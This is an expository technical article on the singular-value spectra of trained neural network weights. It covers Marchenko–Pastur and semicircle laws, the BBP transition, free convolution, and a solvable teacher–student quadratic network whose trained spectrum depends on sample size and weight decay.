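# Singular-Value Spectra of Trained Weight Matrices in High-Dimensional Limits, and How They Change with Sample Size

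## What do the singular values of a weight matrix show, and what does pure noise look like?

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by one such matrix, W. A large weight matrix has millions of entries, and single entries mean little on their own. The singular values of W are a much shorter list of non-negative numbers, each measuring how strongly W stretches its input along a particular direction. Before training, the entries are random, and random matrix theory, the branch of probability that studies large random matrices, predicts almost all of the singular values. Training moves some of them well outside the range that random entries can produce, and with enough data it may move a whole group.

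For a few simplified networks, theorists can calculate the singular values of a trained weight matrix as a function of the number of training samples. They treat the matrix as a signal mixed with noise, so they start from exact results for the singular values of noise alone and for how strong a signal must be to change them visibly.

### Singular values and the spectral density

Every real matrix W with d rows and p columns factors as

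W = U Σ Vᵀ,

where U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and Σ is zero except for the singular values ν₁ ≥ ν₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal. The columns of V and U are the right and left singular vectors, and they come in pairs: W sends the k-th right singular vector to νₖ times the k-th left one. A matrix of rank r has exactly r non-zero singular values, so a matrix that responds to only a few input directions has a list that is mostly zeros.

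Most theorems in random matrix theory concern the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices. They apply to the singular values of W through the symmetric matrix WᵀW = V ΣᵀΣ Vᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squares of those singular values. The two sets of values contain the same information, but their graphs look different because squaring pushes small values together and large ones apart. For example, singular values of 0.1 and 3 become eigenvalues of 0.01 and 9. If the eigenvalues have density ρ(x), the density of the singular values at ν is 2ν ρ(ν²).

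The spectral density is the smooth curve that a histogram of the singular values approaches as the matrix grows. The singular values of a 3-by-3 random matrix change visibly from draw to draw, while two independent 3,000-by-3,000 draws give nearly identical histograms. The limiting curve depends on the shape of the matrix, so the ratio c = p/d is held fixed as both sides grow. The bulk is the continuous part of the curve, which holds a fixed fraction of all the values. One isolated value among d makes up only 1/d of the histogram and vanishes from the density in the limit, so outliers have to be calculated separately.

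### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Let the entries of W be independent, with mean zero and variance 1/d. Each column then has squared length close to 1, and two different columns are nearly orthogonal, with an inner product of order 1/√d. With only a few columns, WᵀW is almost the identity matrix and every singular value is close to 1. With p = cd columns there are so many of these small inner products that their joint effect survives the limit, and the eigenvalues of WᵀW spread out over an interval. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives their density:

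ρ(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πcx), for x between x₋ = (1 − √c)² and x₊ = (1 + √c)².

When c exceeds 1, the rank of WᵀW is smaller than its number of columns, so a fraction 1 − 1/c of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. Changing the variance of the entries from 1/d to σ²/d multiplies every singular value by σ.

In terms of singular values ν, the density for c up to 1 is √(4c − (ν² − 1 − c)²) / (πcν) on the interval from 1 − √c to 1 + √c. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) use this form in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. For a square matrix, c = 1, so the singular values run from 0 to 2 and the density simplifies to √(4 − ν²)/π. This curve is a quarter of an ellipse, highest at zero, and about 61% of the values lie below 1. With d rows and half as many columns, √c is about 0.71 and the values run from about 0.29 to 1.71. The average squared singular value is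 1 in both cases, but a singular value of 1.9 would be a clear outlier only in the narrower matrix.

When a noise matrix W is square, the density of its singular values is almost flat near zero. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of those singular values, and their density grows without bound near zero, like 1/√x. Many tiny eigenvalues are therefore no evidence of low rank, because square noise matrices produce them too.

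Random initial weights fit this description, since standard initialisation draws the entries independently, with a variance inversely proportional to one of the matrix's dimensions. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compare the spectra of three trained language models with the law and look for learned structure where the measured spectrum deviates from it.

### The semicircle law

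Some of the matrices in the theory of learning are symmetric, and symmetric noise has a different law. Let Z be a symmetric d-by-d matrix whose entries above the diagonal are independent, with mean zero and variance δ²/d. The number δ is the noise level. Eigenvalues of Z can have either sign, and their limiting density is

ρ(x) = √(4δ² − x²) / (2πδ²), for x between −2δ and 2δ.

The diagonal has too few entries to affect the limit. In the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, the standard model of symmetric noise, diagonal entries have twice the variance of the others, but the limit is the same semicircle. When c is small, the Marchenko–Pastur density of WᵀW is also nearly a semicircle, with radius 2√c and centre 1, because the inner products between columns then behave like the entries of Z.

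One function does most of the work in what follows. Let g(z) be the average of 1/(z − λ) over all eigenvalues λ of Z, for a number z outside the spectrum. In the limit this average, the Stieltjes or Cauchy transform, solves a quadratic equation,

δ²g² − zg + 1 = 0, so that g(z) = (z − √(z² − 4δ²)) / (2δ²) for z above 2δ.

The square root is imaginary for z between −2δ and 2δ, so these two values are the edges of the spectrum. Between them, the semicircle density is the absolute value of the imaginary part of g, divided by π.

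### When one signal shows through the noise

Adding a signal along a single direction to the noise Z gives M = s uuᵀ + Z, where u is a unit vector and s > 0 is the strength of the signal. The signal term alone has one non-zero eigenvalue, s. We want to know whether the signal can be detected from the spectrum of M.

Almost all of the spectrum stays where it was. Adding a rank-one matrix can only move each eigenvalue as far as its neighbour, a property called interlacing, so the limiting density of M is still the semicircle, as *Outliers in spectrum of sparse Wigner matrices* (2019) explains. Only the top eigenvalue has room to escape. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, find its position in a few lines. A number z outside the spectrum of Z is an eigenvalue of M exactly when

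s · Σₖ uₖ² / (z − λₖ) = 1,

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of Z and uₖ is the component of u along the k-th eigenvector of Z. If u has no special relation to those eigenvectors, each uₖ² is about 1/d, and the sum turns into the average g(z). The condition becomes g(z) = 1/s. Putting g = 1/s into the quadratic equation gives

z = s + δ²/s.

Outside the bulk, g falls steadily from 1/δ at the edge 2δ towards zero at infinity, so it equals 1/s somewhere only if s is larger than δ. If s is smaller, the top eigenvalue of M stays at 2δ, as it would without the signal. The change at s = δ is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who found it in complex sample covariance matrices. Péché and then Féral and Péché extended it to symmetric and Hermitian noise, according to *Finite-rank perturbations of random band matrices via infinitesimal free probability* (2019).

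The eigenvector changes at the same point. Above the threshold, the squared overlap between the top eigenvector of M and the true direction u is 1 − δ²/s². Below it, the overlap tends to zero. For δ = 1 the formulas give:

| Signal strength s | Largest eigenvalue of M | Squared overlap with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
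| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 |

In the first row, where s = 0.8, the signal stays hidden at the edge of the bulk. The formula s + δ²/s gives 2.05, which would lie outside the bulk, but this is a false root of the quadratic because g(2.05) is 0.8 and the condition requires 1/s = 1.25.

An outlier eigenvalue is always larger than the strength of its signal, because the top eigenvector tilts away from u towards noise directions that happen to increase the eigenvalue. For example, a signal of strength 2 produces an outlier at 2.5 when δ = 1. The excess δ²/s and the missing overlap with u, δ²/s², both measure this tilt.

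*Two short pieces around the Wigner problem* (2018) holds s fixed and varies the noise level δ. As δ rises, the outlier moves outwards, but the edge at 2δ moves faster and reaches it at δ = s. More training data has the opposite effect. It lowers the noise level, so hidden directions emerge one after another, the strongest first.

Real matrices are finite, which blurs the threshold. The largest eigenvalue of pure noise fluctuates by an amount of order δd^(−2/3), about 0.01 when δ = 1 and d = 1,000. In the table, the signal with s = 1.1 produces a value only 0.009 above the edge, so at that size one could not tell from a single spectrum whether the signal is present. If there are several signals and their number stays fixed as d grows, each one above the threshold produces its own outlier, given by the same formula.

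Weight matrices are usually rectangular, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi worked out the corresponding transition for singular values. Suppose the noise matrix has d rows and cd columns, with c at most 1 and entries of variance 1/d. A signal with singular value θ separates from the bulk when θ exceeds c^(1/4), and the outlier sits at √((1 + θ²)(c + θ²))/θ. For the square matrix, the threshold is 1 and the position is θ + 1/θ, as in the symmetric case. For the matrix with half as many columns as rows, the threshold drops to 0.84, and a signal of strength 2 appears at 2.37, above the bulk edge of 1.71. The noise distorts the signal's longer singular vector more, leaving a squared overlap of 0.78, compared with 0.86 for the shorter one.

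All these formulas assume that the signal direction is independent of the noise. Training can violate this assumption because the first gradient steps depend on the random initial weights, so the learned directions depend on those weights too. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) therefore extends the theory.

### Adding two full spectra: free convolution

A single direction is a poor model of a target with many features. If the number of signals grows in proportion to d, they make up a fixed fraction of the spectrum, and the problem becomes adding two matrices that both have a full spectral density.

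The eigenvalues of A + B generally depend on the eigenvectors of A and B as well as on their eigenvalues. But if the eigenvectors of A and B are in random relative position, the spectra of A and B alone determine the limiting spectrum of A + B as the matrices grow, as Biane explains in *Free probability for probabilists*. The operation that combines the two spectra is called free convolution, written ⊞.

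Free convolution differs from the ordinary convolution that describes sums of independent random numbers. Suppose A and B each have half their eigenvalues at +1 and half at −1. If both matrices are diagonal with their entries in random order, the eigenvalues add pairwise, so a quarter of the sums are −2, half are 0 and a quarter are 2. If instead the eigenvectors of B are randomly rotated relative to those of A, the eigenvalues of A + B fill the whole interval from −2 to 2, with density 1/(π√(4 − x²)). *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) gives a similar example with Gaussian numbers on the diagonals. The plain sum has a Gaussian spectrum, and rotating one of the matrices changes that spectrum to the free convolution.

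When one of the two matrices is semicircle noise of level δ, free convolution comes down to one equation. Let μ be the spectral distribution of the other matrix. The transform g of the sum then satisfies

g(z) = average over eigenvalues t drawn from μ of 1 / (z − t − δ²g(z)),

which a computer solves point by point. If every t is zero, this is the quadratic equation of the semicircle again. In other cases the noise smears each cluster of eigenvalues into a band. Take a matrix with one fifth of its eigenvalues at s and the rest at zero. Working through the equation shows two separate bulks when s is above about 1.86δ and a single merged one below. As the fraction of signals shrinks towards zero, this threshold falls to δ, the value for a single direction. A crowd of equally strong signals is harder to separate from the noise than one alone, because the crowd forms a band with a width of its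 own.

### Teacher and student, and why d² samples

In a real network, the true features of the data are unknown, so nobody can check whether an outlier's singular vector points in the right direction. Solvable models avoid this problem with the teacher–student setting, which *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) traces back to work in statistical physics by Gardner and Derrida in 1989. The theorist chooses the weights of a target network, the teacher, which turns random inputs into labels, usually with random error added. A second network, the student, receives only the inputs and labels and has to reproduce the teacher's function. Because the theorist knows the teacher, they can calculate the student's error and the origin of every part of its spectrum.

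The version in Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), *The Nuclear Route*, shows how a spectrum enters. Inputs x are vectors of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The student has m hidden units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and its weights form an m-by-d matrix W. After subtracting its mean, its output is

ŷ = Tr[S X], with S = WᵀW / √(md) and X = (xxᵀ − I) / √d.

The teacher has the same form with its own matrix S*, and its labels are y = Tr[S* X] plus Gaussian noise of variance Δ. Training minimises the sum of (y − ŷ)² over the n samples plus weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. The weights that minimise this total are called the empirical risk minimiser. The squared singular values of W are, up to a constant, the eigenvalues of S, the student's estimate of the target.

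The formula also explains how much data the problem needs. A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and each label gives one noisy linear equation in them. Maillard and colleagues cite a proof that d(d + 1)/2 samples suffice for perfect recovery when the labels have no noise and both networks have at least d hidden units. For d = 1,000 there are 500,500 unknowns, so a few thousand samples would leave more than a hundred unknowns per equation. In that range, where the number of samples n is proportional to d, *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) finds that kernel methods, which fit a linear model to features fixed in advance, do as well as any method can. Neural networks do better than kernel methods once n is of order d². A target with only a few directions has of order d unknowns and needs correspondingly fewer samples.

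The high-dimensional limit in these models therefore sends d, n and the widths of both networks to infinity together, with the sample ratio α = n/d² and the ratios of width to dimension fixed. If n grew faster than d², the student would recover the target and the noise would disappear from its spectrum. If n grew more slowly, the student could not learn a target with on the order of d equally strong features. Fixing the ratios keeps signal and noise comparable in strength, and the result can be plotted against α. Erba and colleagues found excellent agreement between their limiting formulas for the error and simulations with d as small as 50, so the infinite limit loses little accuracy in practice.

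In this limit, too little data and noisy labels together affect the student much like adding a symmetric noise matrix of level δ to S*. The law of the trained weights therefore starts from the free convolution of the target's spectrum with a semicircle.

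## Which limiting law describes the weights of a trained two-layer network?

Erba and colleagues give the limiting law for the quadratic student described above, which has m hidden units. The matrix S = WᵀW/√(md) determines the student's output. In the limit of large d, the trained S has the same spectrum as the matrix obtained by adding δ times a random symmetric matrix to the target S*, subtracting a cutoff τ from every eigenvalue of the sum, and then replacing the negative eigenvalues with zero. The singular values of the trained W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of S, up to a constant factor. Two equations determine δ and τ from the number of samples, the label noise, the weight decay and the eigenvalues of the target.

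### From the weights to one symmetric matrix

The student's output is ŷ = Tr[S X], with X = (xxᵀ − I)/√d, so any two weight matrices with the same S compute the same function. For example, multiplying W from the left by an orthogonal matrix mixes the hidden units but leaves WᵀW, and therefore S, unchanged. The data can therefore identify S but not W itself. S determines the singular values and right singular vectors of W.

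S has no negative eigenvalues, because vᵀSv = |Wv|²/√(md) for every vector v, and its rank is at most m. If m is at least d, the rank limit has no effect, and the student can represent every symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. A W with (md)^(1/4) S^(1/2) in its first d rows and zeros in the others produces a given S. The representable matrices then form a convex set. The squared error is a non-convex polynomial of degree four in W, but it is convex in S because ŷ is linear in S.

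Weight decay has an equally simple form in terms of S. Writing ‖W‖² for the sum of the squared weights and ‖S‖∗ for the nuclear norm,

‖W‖² = Tr[WᵀW] = √(md) Tr S,

Tr S = sum of the eigenvalues of S = ‖S‖∗.

The last step holds because no eigenvalue of S is negative. The proof is short because both factors of WᵀW come from the same matrix W. An attention layer has two different factors, so it needs a longer proof.

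Training thus minimises

Σ (y − Tr[S X])² + λ̃ d Tr S, with λ̃ = λ√(m/d),

over all symmetric S without negative eigenvalues, where the sum runs over the n samples. This is a case of matrix sensing, the problem of reconstructing a matrix from linear measurements of it, which statisticians studied long before anyone connected it with quadratic networks.

The penalty on the squares of the weights has become a linear penalty on the eigenvalues of S. In one dimension, minimising (s − a)² + 2τs over s ≥ 0 gives s = a − τ if a is larger than τ, and exactly zero otherwise. With a squared penalty, minimising (s − a)² + cs² gives s = a/(1 + c), which is smaller than a but zero only if a is. Weight decay therefore favours an S of low rank, and a student with very many hidden units ends up with weights that span few directions. Erba's lecture slides, *Feature Learning in Quadratic Networks and Attention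 Layers*, describe this as a wide network learning narrow weights.

### Why gradient descent reaches the same minimum

If m is at least d, the loss has no poor local minima in which gradient descent on W could end, even though the loss is not convex in W. Erba and colleagues cite a general theorem for this, but there is also a short direct argument.

Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the penalised loss with respect to the entries of S. At a local minimum the derivative with respect to W vanishes, so WG = 0. If W has rank d, then G = 0 and S solves the convex problem. If W has lower rank, there is a unit vector u with uᵀW = 0. Adding t·uvᵀ to W, for a small number t and any vector v, changes WᵀW by t²vvᵀ and changes the loss by t²vᵀGv/√(md) to leading order. No small change to W can lower the loss at a local minimum, so vᵀGv ≥ 0 for every v. Together with WG = 0, this is exactly the condition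 for S to minimise a convex function over matrices without negative eigenvalues.

Every local minimum in W therefore gives the same S. The argument does not show how quickly training reaches a minimum, and it does not rule out saddle points such as W = 0, where the gradient is zero but the loss can usually still fall. Training avoids that point by starting from small random weights.

### Replacing the inputs by Gaussian matrices

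The matrices X are awkward to analyse. Each has about d²/2 different entries, but only d random numbers determine them. What enters the loss, however, is only the measured value Tr[S X]. For a fixed S with eigenvalues s₁, …, s_d, this value is

Tr[S X] = Σᵢ sᵢ(zᵢ² − 1)/√d,

where the zᵢ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. If no small group of eigenvalues dominates, the central limit theorem makes the sum nearly Gaussian, with variance 2Tr[S²]/d. A random matrix Z from the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, with noise level 1, gives a value Tr[S Z] that is exactly Gaussian with the same variance.

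Gaussian universality means that replacing X with an independent Z in every sample does not change the limiting loss, test error or spectrum. The trained S depends on all the samples, so the calculation for a fixed S does not prove this. The proof replaces X gradually, using the measurement matrices cos(t)X + sin(t)Z, and shows that the expected minimum loss stays the same as t goes from 0 to π/2. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (Xu, Maillard and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method from work on fitting ellipsoids to random points, a problem with no teacher.

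They require Tr[S X] to be close to Gaussian uniformly over all matrices S whose eigenvalues stay below a fixed bound, which Gaussian inputs satisfy. The bound excludes eigenvalues s of order √d, because the term s(z² − 1)/√d from even one of them would be as large as all the other terms together and far from Gaussian. Some of the power-law targets in later work have such eigenvalues.

Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so rotating the target S* rotates the trained S in the same way, and the result depends only on the eigenvalues of S*. The same symmetry puts the eigenvectors of the target and the noise in random relative position, as free convolution requires.

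### Two equations for the noise and the cutoff

Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm for problems with Gaussian measurements. Each step starts from an estimate of S, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the errors, which gives a matrix R. The algorithm then applies the penalty and the constraint by subtracting a cutoff from the eigenvalues of R and setting any that become negative to zero, which gives the next estimate.

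So far this resembles ordinary gradient descent on S. Gradient descent reuses the same samples at every step, so its errors depend on the measurement matrices in an increasingly complicated way. Approximate message passing includes a correction, the Onsager term, that cancels this dependence in the limit. At every step R then behaves like S* plus a fresh Gaussian symmetric matrix, and only the noise level changes. State evolution is the recursion that gives the noise level at each step from the level at the previous one.

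Erba and colleagues choose the steps so that the algorithm converges to the minimiser of the convex problem. The fixed point of state evolution therefore describes the trained network, even if it was trained with another method.

Let E be the limit of ‖S − S*‖²/d, the mean squared error in the matrix, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. It equals half the expected squared error on a new label without noise, which is how the paper defines test error. At the fixed point, the effective noise satisfies

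δ² = (E + Δ/2) / (2α).

The target has about d²/2 unknown entries, so 2α = n/(d²/2) is the number of samples per unknown. The label noise Δ and the error E contribute to the noise. E contributes because whatever the student has not yet learned about the target disturbs its estimate of the rest. More samples average out both.

The cutoff is

τ = λ̃ε, with 1/ε = 4(n − p)/d².

Here p is the effective number of parameters that the student fits. Each pair of eigenvalues of R adds one to p if both lie above the cutoff, zero if both lie below it, and a fraction if they lie on opposite sides. If all eigenvalues lie above the cutoff, p is about d²/2. When p is close to the number of samples n, the same weight decay produces a larger cutoff. When p is negligible, τ is λ̃/(4α), which also follows from balancing the penalty against the average curvature of the squared error.

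The paper expresses both relations through one function. Let μₐ be the eigenvalue density of S* + aZ, which is the free convolution of the target's spectrum with a semicircle of level a, and let

J(a, b) = ∫ μₐ(x)(x − b)² dx, integrated over x > b.

Write Q* for the average squared eigenvalue of the target. Then δ and ε are the unique positive solution of

4αδ − δ/ε = ∂J/∂a,

Q* + Δ/2 + 2αδ² − δ²/ε = J − τ ∂J/∂b,

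with J and its derivatives evaluated at a = δ and b = τ = λ̃ε. The equation with ∂J/∂a is the relation for the cutoff, since ∂J/∂a equals 4δp/d². The one with Q* makes δ consistent, by requiring that the error E implied by δ be the actual error of the matrix one gets from S* + δZ after applying the cutoff.

In practice, iterating state evolution solves these equations numerically. For a teacher with independent random weights, finding the density μₐ at each point means solving a cubic equation.

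### The law

Let F_δ(τ) be the fraction of eigenvalues of S* + δZ that lie below τ. The spectrum of the trained S then consists of

- an atom at zero, holding a fraction F_δ(τ) of the eigenvalues;
- a continuous part with density μ_δ(x + τ) for x > 0.

Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, state the law in this form. Erba and colleagues give it for the singular values of W/(md)^(1/4), which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of S. The atom is the same, and the density of the singular values at x > 0 is

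2x μ_δ(x² + τ).

The factor 2x comes from changing variables from eigenvalues to singular values. The argument is x² + τ because squaring the singular value x gives an eigenvalue of S, and adding τ back gives the eigenvalue of S* + δZ from which it came. The density μ_δ contains the information about the target, blurred by noise of level δ.

The singular values of a square noise matrix are densest near zero. If the cutoff falls inside a band of μ_δ, the factor 2x instead makes the density of the trained spectrum's continuous part fall linearly to zero as x approaches zero, and the remaining singular values are in the atom.

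A target with all its eigenvalues equal to 2 shows how the law depends on the sample ratio. When all the eigenvalues of S* + δZ lie above the cutoff, p is d²/2, and the equations reduce to τ = λ̃/(4α − 2) and δ² = (τ² + Δ/2)/(2α − 1). With label noise Δ = 0.5 and λ̃ = 0.1 they give:

| Sample ratio α | Effective noise δ | Cutoff τ | Eigenvalues of S | Singular values of W/(md)^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
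| 1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.95 to 2.95 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.010 | 1.54 to 2.44 | 1.24 to 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 1.77 to 2.23 | 1.33 to 1.49 |

The true singular value is √2, about 1.41. The trained values form a band around it that narrows as the sample size grows. All the spread in this example comes from the effective noise.

At the other extreme, the target is zero and the labels are pure noise. With α = 1, Δ = 0.5 and λ̃ = 1.34, the equations give δ ≈ 0.36 and τ ≈ 0.36. The semicircle runs from −0.72 to 0.72, and about 80% of it lies below the cutoff, so training sets about 80% of the student's singular values to zero. The rest form a band of learned noise between 0 and 0.60. Above λ̃ = 4√(αΔ), which is 2.83 here, the cutoff exceeds the upper edge of the semicircle and training sets every weight to zero. If λ̃ is very small, half of the singular values are still zero, because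 S cannot have negative eigenvalues.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem holds for every positive α and λ and for any label noise, provided that the target's spectrum converges to a limit with finite first and second moments. The statement about singular values also requires that limit to be supported on a bounded interval, because the universality argument works for the averages of the powers of the eigenvalues of S, and these averages determine the whole distribution when the spectrum is bounded.

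Erba and colleagues sketch the universality step of the proof and refer to other papers for the details. They also adopt the assumptions of Xu and colleagues that the target is random, its distribution does not change under rotation, and its eigenvalue distribution satisfies a convexity condition. Gaussian teachers satisfy a slightly weaker form of this condition, except when the ratio of the teacher's hidden units to d tends to exactly 1. In that case the proof lacks one inequality, though nothing suggests that the law itself fails.

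The law requires positive weight decay because without it many matrices S may fit the training data perfectly, and the starting point determines which one training finds. Maillard and colleagues trained quadratic networks without weight decay on noiseless labels, starting from random weights with the same distribution as the teacher's. Each run ended with about twice the smallest achievable test error, apparently at a random one of the perfect fits. Averaging the predictions over many starting points brought the error very close to the optimum. The law does not describe such runs, but it does extend to the limit in which λ tends to zero from above, where training selects the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

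The width m appears in the equations only through λ̃ = λ√(m/d). A student with 4d hidden units and half the weight decay therefore learns the same S as one with d hidden units. Adding hidden units beyond d does not add noise to the spectrum, no matter how far the weights outnumber the samples.

Students with fewer than d hidden units can also obey the law. The minimiser has rank (1 − F_δ(τ))d, so a student can represent it if m is larger than this. (The paper's text gives the rank as F, but its density formula puts a fraction F of the spectrum at zero.) In the pure-noise example above, a student with 0.2d hidden units is wide enough. If m is smaller than the rank of the minimiser, the rank constraint makes the problem for S non-convex, and the theorem no longer applies. For students that are wide enough but have m < d, the theorem describes only the global minimum. Gradient descent might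 stop elsewhere, because the argument that excludes poor local minima requires m ≥ d.

The student so far sums its hidden units' outputs with equal positive weights, so it can learn only targets without negative eigenvalues. An appendix to the paper removes this restriction by giving at least d hidden units the weight +1 and at least d others the weight −1. Weight decay again becomes the nuclear norm, now the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues. The cutoff sets eigenvalues of S* + δZ between −τ and τ to zero and moves the others towards zero by τ. The equations for δ and ε keep their form, with J taken over both tails of the spectrum.

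### Numerical checks

Erba and colleagues trained networks with d = 400 on labels from a random teacher with 0.2d hidden units, using label noise Δ = 0.5 and weight decay λ = 0.02. The sample ratios were 0.3, 0.55 and 1, or 48,000, 88,000 and 160,000 samples. In this target, 80% of the singular values are zero and the others lie between about 0.83 and 2.16, on the scale of W/(md)^(1/4). Judged by eye, histograms of the trained singular values, pooled over 16 runs, follow the predicted density closely at all three ratios. No parameter is fitted to the histograms, since the equations determine both δ and τ.

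These runs used L-BFGS, a variant of gradient descent that converges faster by estimating the curvature of the loss. Plain gradient descent provided a separate check on the test error. At d = 300, with noiseless labels and several strengths of weight decay, the test error after 10,000 steps agreed with the theory even where the error was so small that a slight failure to converge would have been visible.

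Numerical experiments also tested the reduction from W to S. One set used a general-purpose solver on the convex problem for S at d = 50 and d = 100, and the other trained the weights W by L-BFGS at d = 300. Both sets of test errors lie on the theoretical curve.

All of these experiments use Gaussian inputs and a quadratic teacher. They confirm the calculation and the claim about gradient descent but do not test whether the law holds for other data or networks.

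### Ridge penalties and the Bayes-optimal estimate

Since the student's output is linear in S, one might expect the theory of linear regression to give the same answer. It does not, because of the penalty. Kernel ridge regression on the products xᵢxⱼ fits the same linear form, but it penalises the sum of the squared entries of S, which is the sum of its squared eigenvalues. If S may have eigenvalues of either sign, the same method as above gives the minimiser (S* + δZ)/(1 + c), where c grows with the penalty. Its error is

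E = (c²Q* + δ²)/(1 + c)².

The ridge regression error depends on the target only through Q*, the target's average squared eigenvalue. A target with all eigenvalues equal to 1 and a target with 4% of its eigenvalues at 5 and the rest at zero both have Q* = 1, so ridge regression makes the same error on both. Yet the second has only about 0.04d² unknowns, compared with 0.5d² for the first. Nuclear norm regularization benefits from this difference because a suitable cutoff removes most of the noise from the 96% of directions that carry no signal, and lowers the large eigenvalues only moderately. A ridge penalty cannot do this, since it shrinks signal and noise by the same factor and sets no eigenvalue to zero.

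Comparison with the best possible estimator shows how much accuracy is lost to the cutoff. Maillard and colleagues studied this Bayes-optimal estimate, which averages over all matrices S that could have produced the data, weighted by their probability. Computing it requires the distribution of the teacher's weights and the level of the label noise, neither of which is available when training a network. They derived its error with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and outlined a way to prove the result. Xu and colleagues later proved it in a different way.

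The calculation begins in the same way, with the reduction to S and the replacement of the inputs by Gaussian matrices. It even leads to the same relation between E and the effective noise, δ² = (E + Δ/2)/(2α), if Δ is the variance of the noise in Tr[S* X]. The difference lies in the treatment of the eigenvalues of S* + δZ. Weight decay turns each eigenvalue x into x − τ or zero. The Bayes-optimal estimate turns it into

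x − 2δ²h(x),

where h(x) is the average of 1/(x − t) over all eigenvalues t of S* + δZ, taken as a principal value so that the terms close to x cancel. The correction thus varies along the spectrum and depends on the target's eigenvalue distribution.

When all the target's eigenvalues equal 2, h(x) is (x − 2)/(2δ²) inside the band, so the formula returns exactly 2 for every x. The estimate is perfect because the prior information determines this target. The student is trained only on the labels, and at α = 1 its eigenvalues range from 0.95 to 2.95.

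The two estimates also differ at zero. The trained spectrum has an atom there, which comes from the nuclear-norm penalty and the constraint that S has no negative eigenvalues. The Bayes-optimal S has no zero eigenvalues as long as the data leave the target uncertain, even if the target has low rank, because it averages over many low-rank matrices and that average has full rank.

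## How many samples does it take for learned directions to separate from the noise?

Learned directions separate from the noise once the effective noise δ falls below a threshold that depends only on the eigenvalues of the target. The number of samples needed also depends on the label noise and the weight decay. The random target in the experiments of Erba and colleagues, which has 0.2d hidden units, requires about 0.65d² samples. Targets with few hidden units need far fewer, roughly in proportion to d times the number of hidden units.

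### From mostly zeros to two bulks

In this random target, 80% of the eigenvalues are zero and the others lie between 0.68 and 4.68, or between 0.83 and 2.16 as singular values of W/(md)^(1/4). Solving the two equations for δ and the cutoff τ numerically, with label noise Δ = 0.5, weight decay λ = 0.02 and m = d, gives approximately:

| Sample ratio α | Effective noise δ | Cutoff τ | Share of singular values at zero | Range of the others |
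|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 84% | 0 to 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 48% | 0 to 2.3 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 43% | 0 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.007 | 42% | 0 to 0.85 and 0.91 to 2.18 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.0005 | 40% | 0 to 0.45 and 0.83 to 2.16 |

The middle three rows are the sample ratios at which Erba and colleagues compared the theory with trained networks.

At α = 0.05 there are ten unknowns for every sample. The effective number of fitted parameters p cannot exceed the number of samples n, and the cutoff grows as p approaches n. Even a weight decay of 0.02 therefore produces a cutoff of 4.7, which is larger than any eigenvalue of the target. A direction survives only if noise happens to raise its eigenvalue above the cutoff, and 84% of the singular values are zero.

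Between α = 0.05 and α = 0.3, the sample size grows sixfold and δ² falls by about the same factor. The student has still learned little, since its error E falls only from about 1.1 to 1.0. The cutoff drops much more, because there are now enough samples for half of the directions to be non-zero. The result is a single bulk that reaches slightly beyond the largest singular value of the target.

From α = 0.3 to 0.55 the sample size less than doubles, but δ² falls by a factor of more than four. Since δ² = (E + Δ/2)/(2α), it falls faster than 1/α because E also falls, to about 0.3, as the student learns. The bulk is still in one piece, with noise and learned features overlapping in the middle.

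The bulk splits at α ≈ 0.65, when δ has fallen to 0.60. At α = 1 the gap runs only from 0.85 to 0.91, so it could be invisible in a coarse histogram. With ten times as many samples, the gap is obvious. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar sequence, with stages named rank collapse, bleed-out and the appearance of outliers.

With more data, the share of zeros settles near 40%, half the target's 80%. When the cutoff is tiny, about half of the noise eigenvalues are negative and become zero, while the other half remain as small positive values. The student then has rank 0.6d, three times the rank of the target. More data shrinks the values in this lower bulk towards zero, but they stay positive.

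### The condition for a gap

For a number u that is not an eigenvalue of the target, let G(u) be the average of 1/(u − t) over the target's eigenvalues t. The equation for free convolution with a semicircle says that the transform g of S* + δZ satisfies g(z) = G(u) with u = z − δ²g(z). Solving for z gives

z = u + δ²G(u).

In a gap of the noisy spectrum, g(z) is real and falls as z increases, so u rises with z. The derivative of z with respect to u must therefore be positive, which means that

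∫ μ*(dt)/(u − t)² < 1/δ²,

where μ* is the eigenvalue distribution of the target. A gap opens as soon as this inequality holds for some u between two groups of target eigenvalues, and the formula for z gives its position. Biane proved the criterion in 1997. Capitaine, Donati-Martin and colleagues (2010), in *Free convolution with a semicircular distribution and eigenvalues of spiked deformations*, extended it to single outliers next to an arbitrary bulk. If all but one of the target's eigenvalues are zero, the integral is 1/u² and the criterion reduces to the BBP transition.

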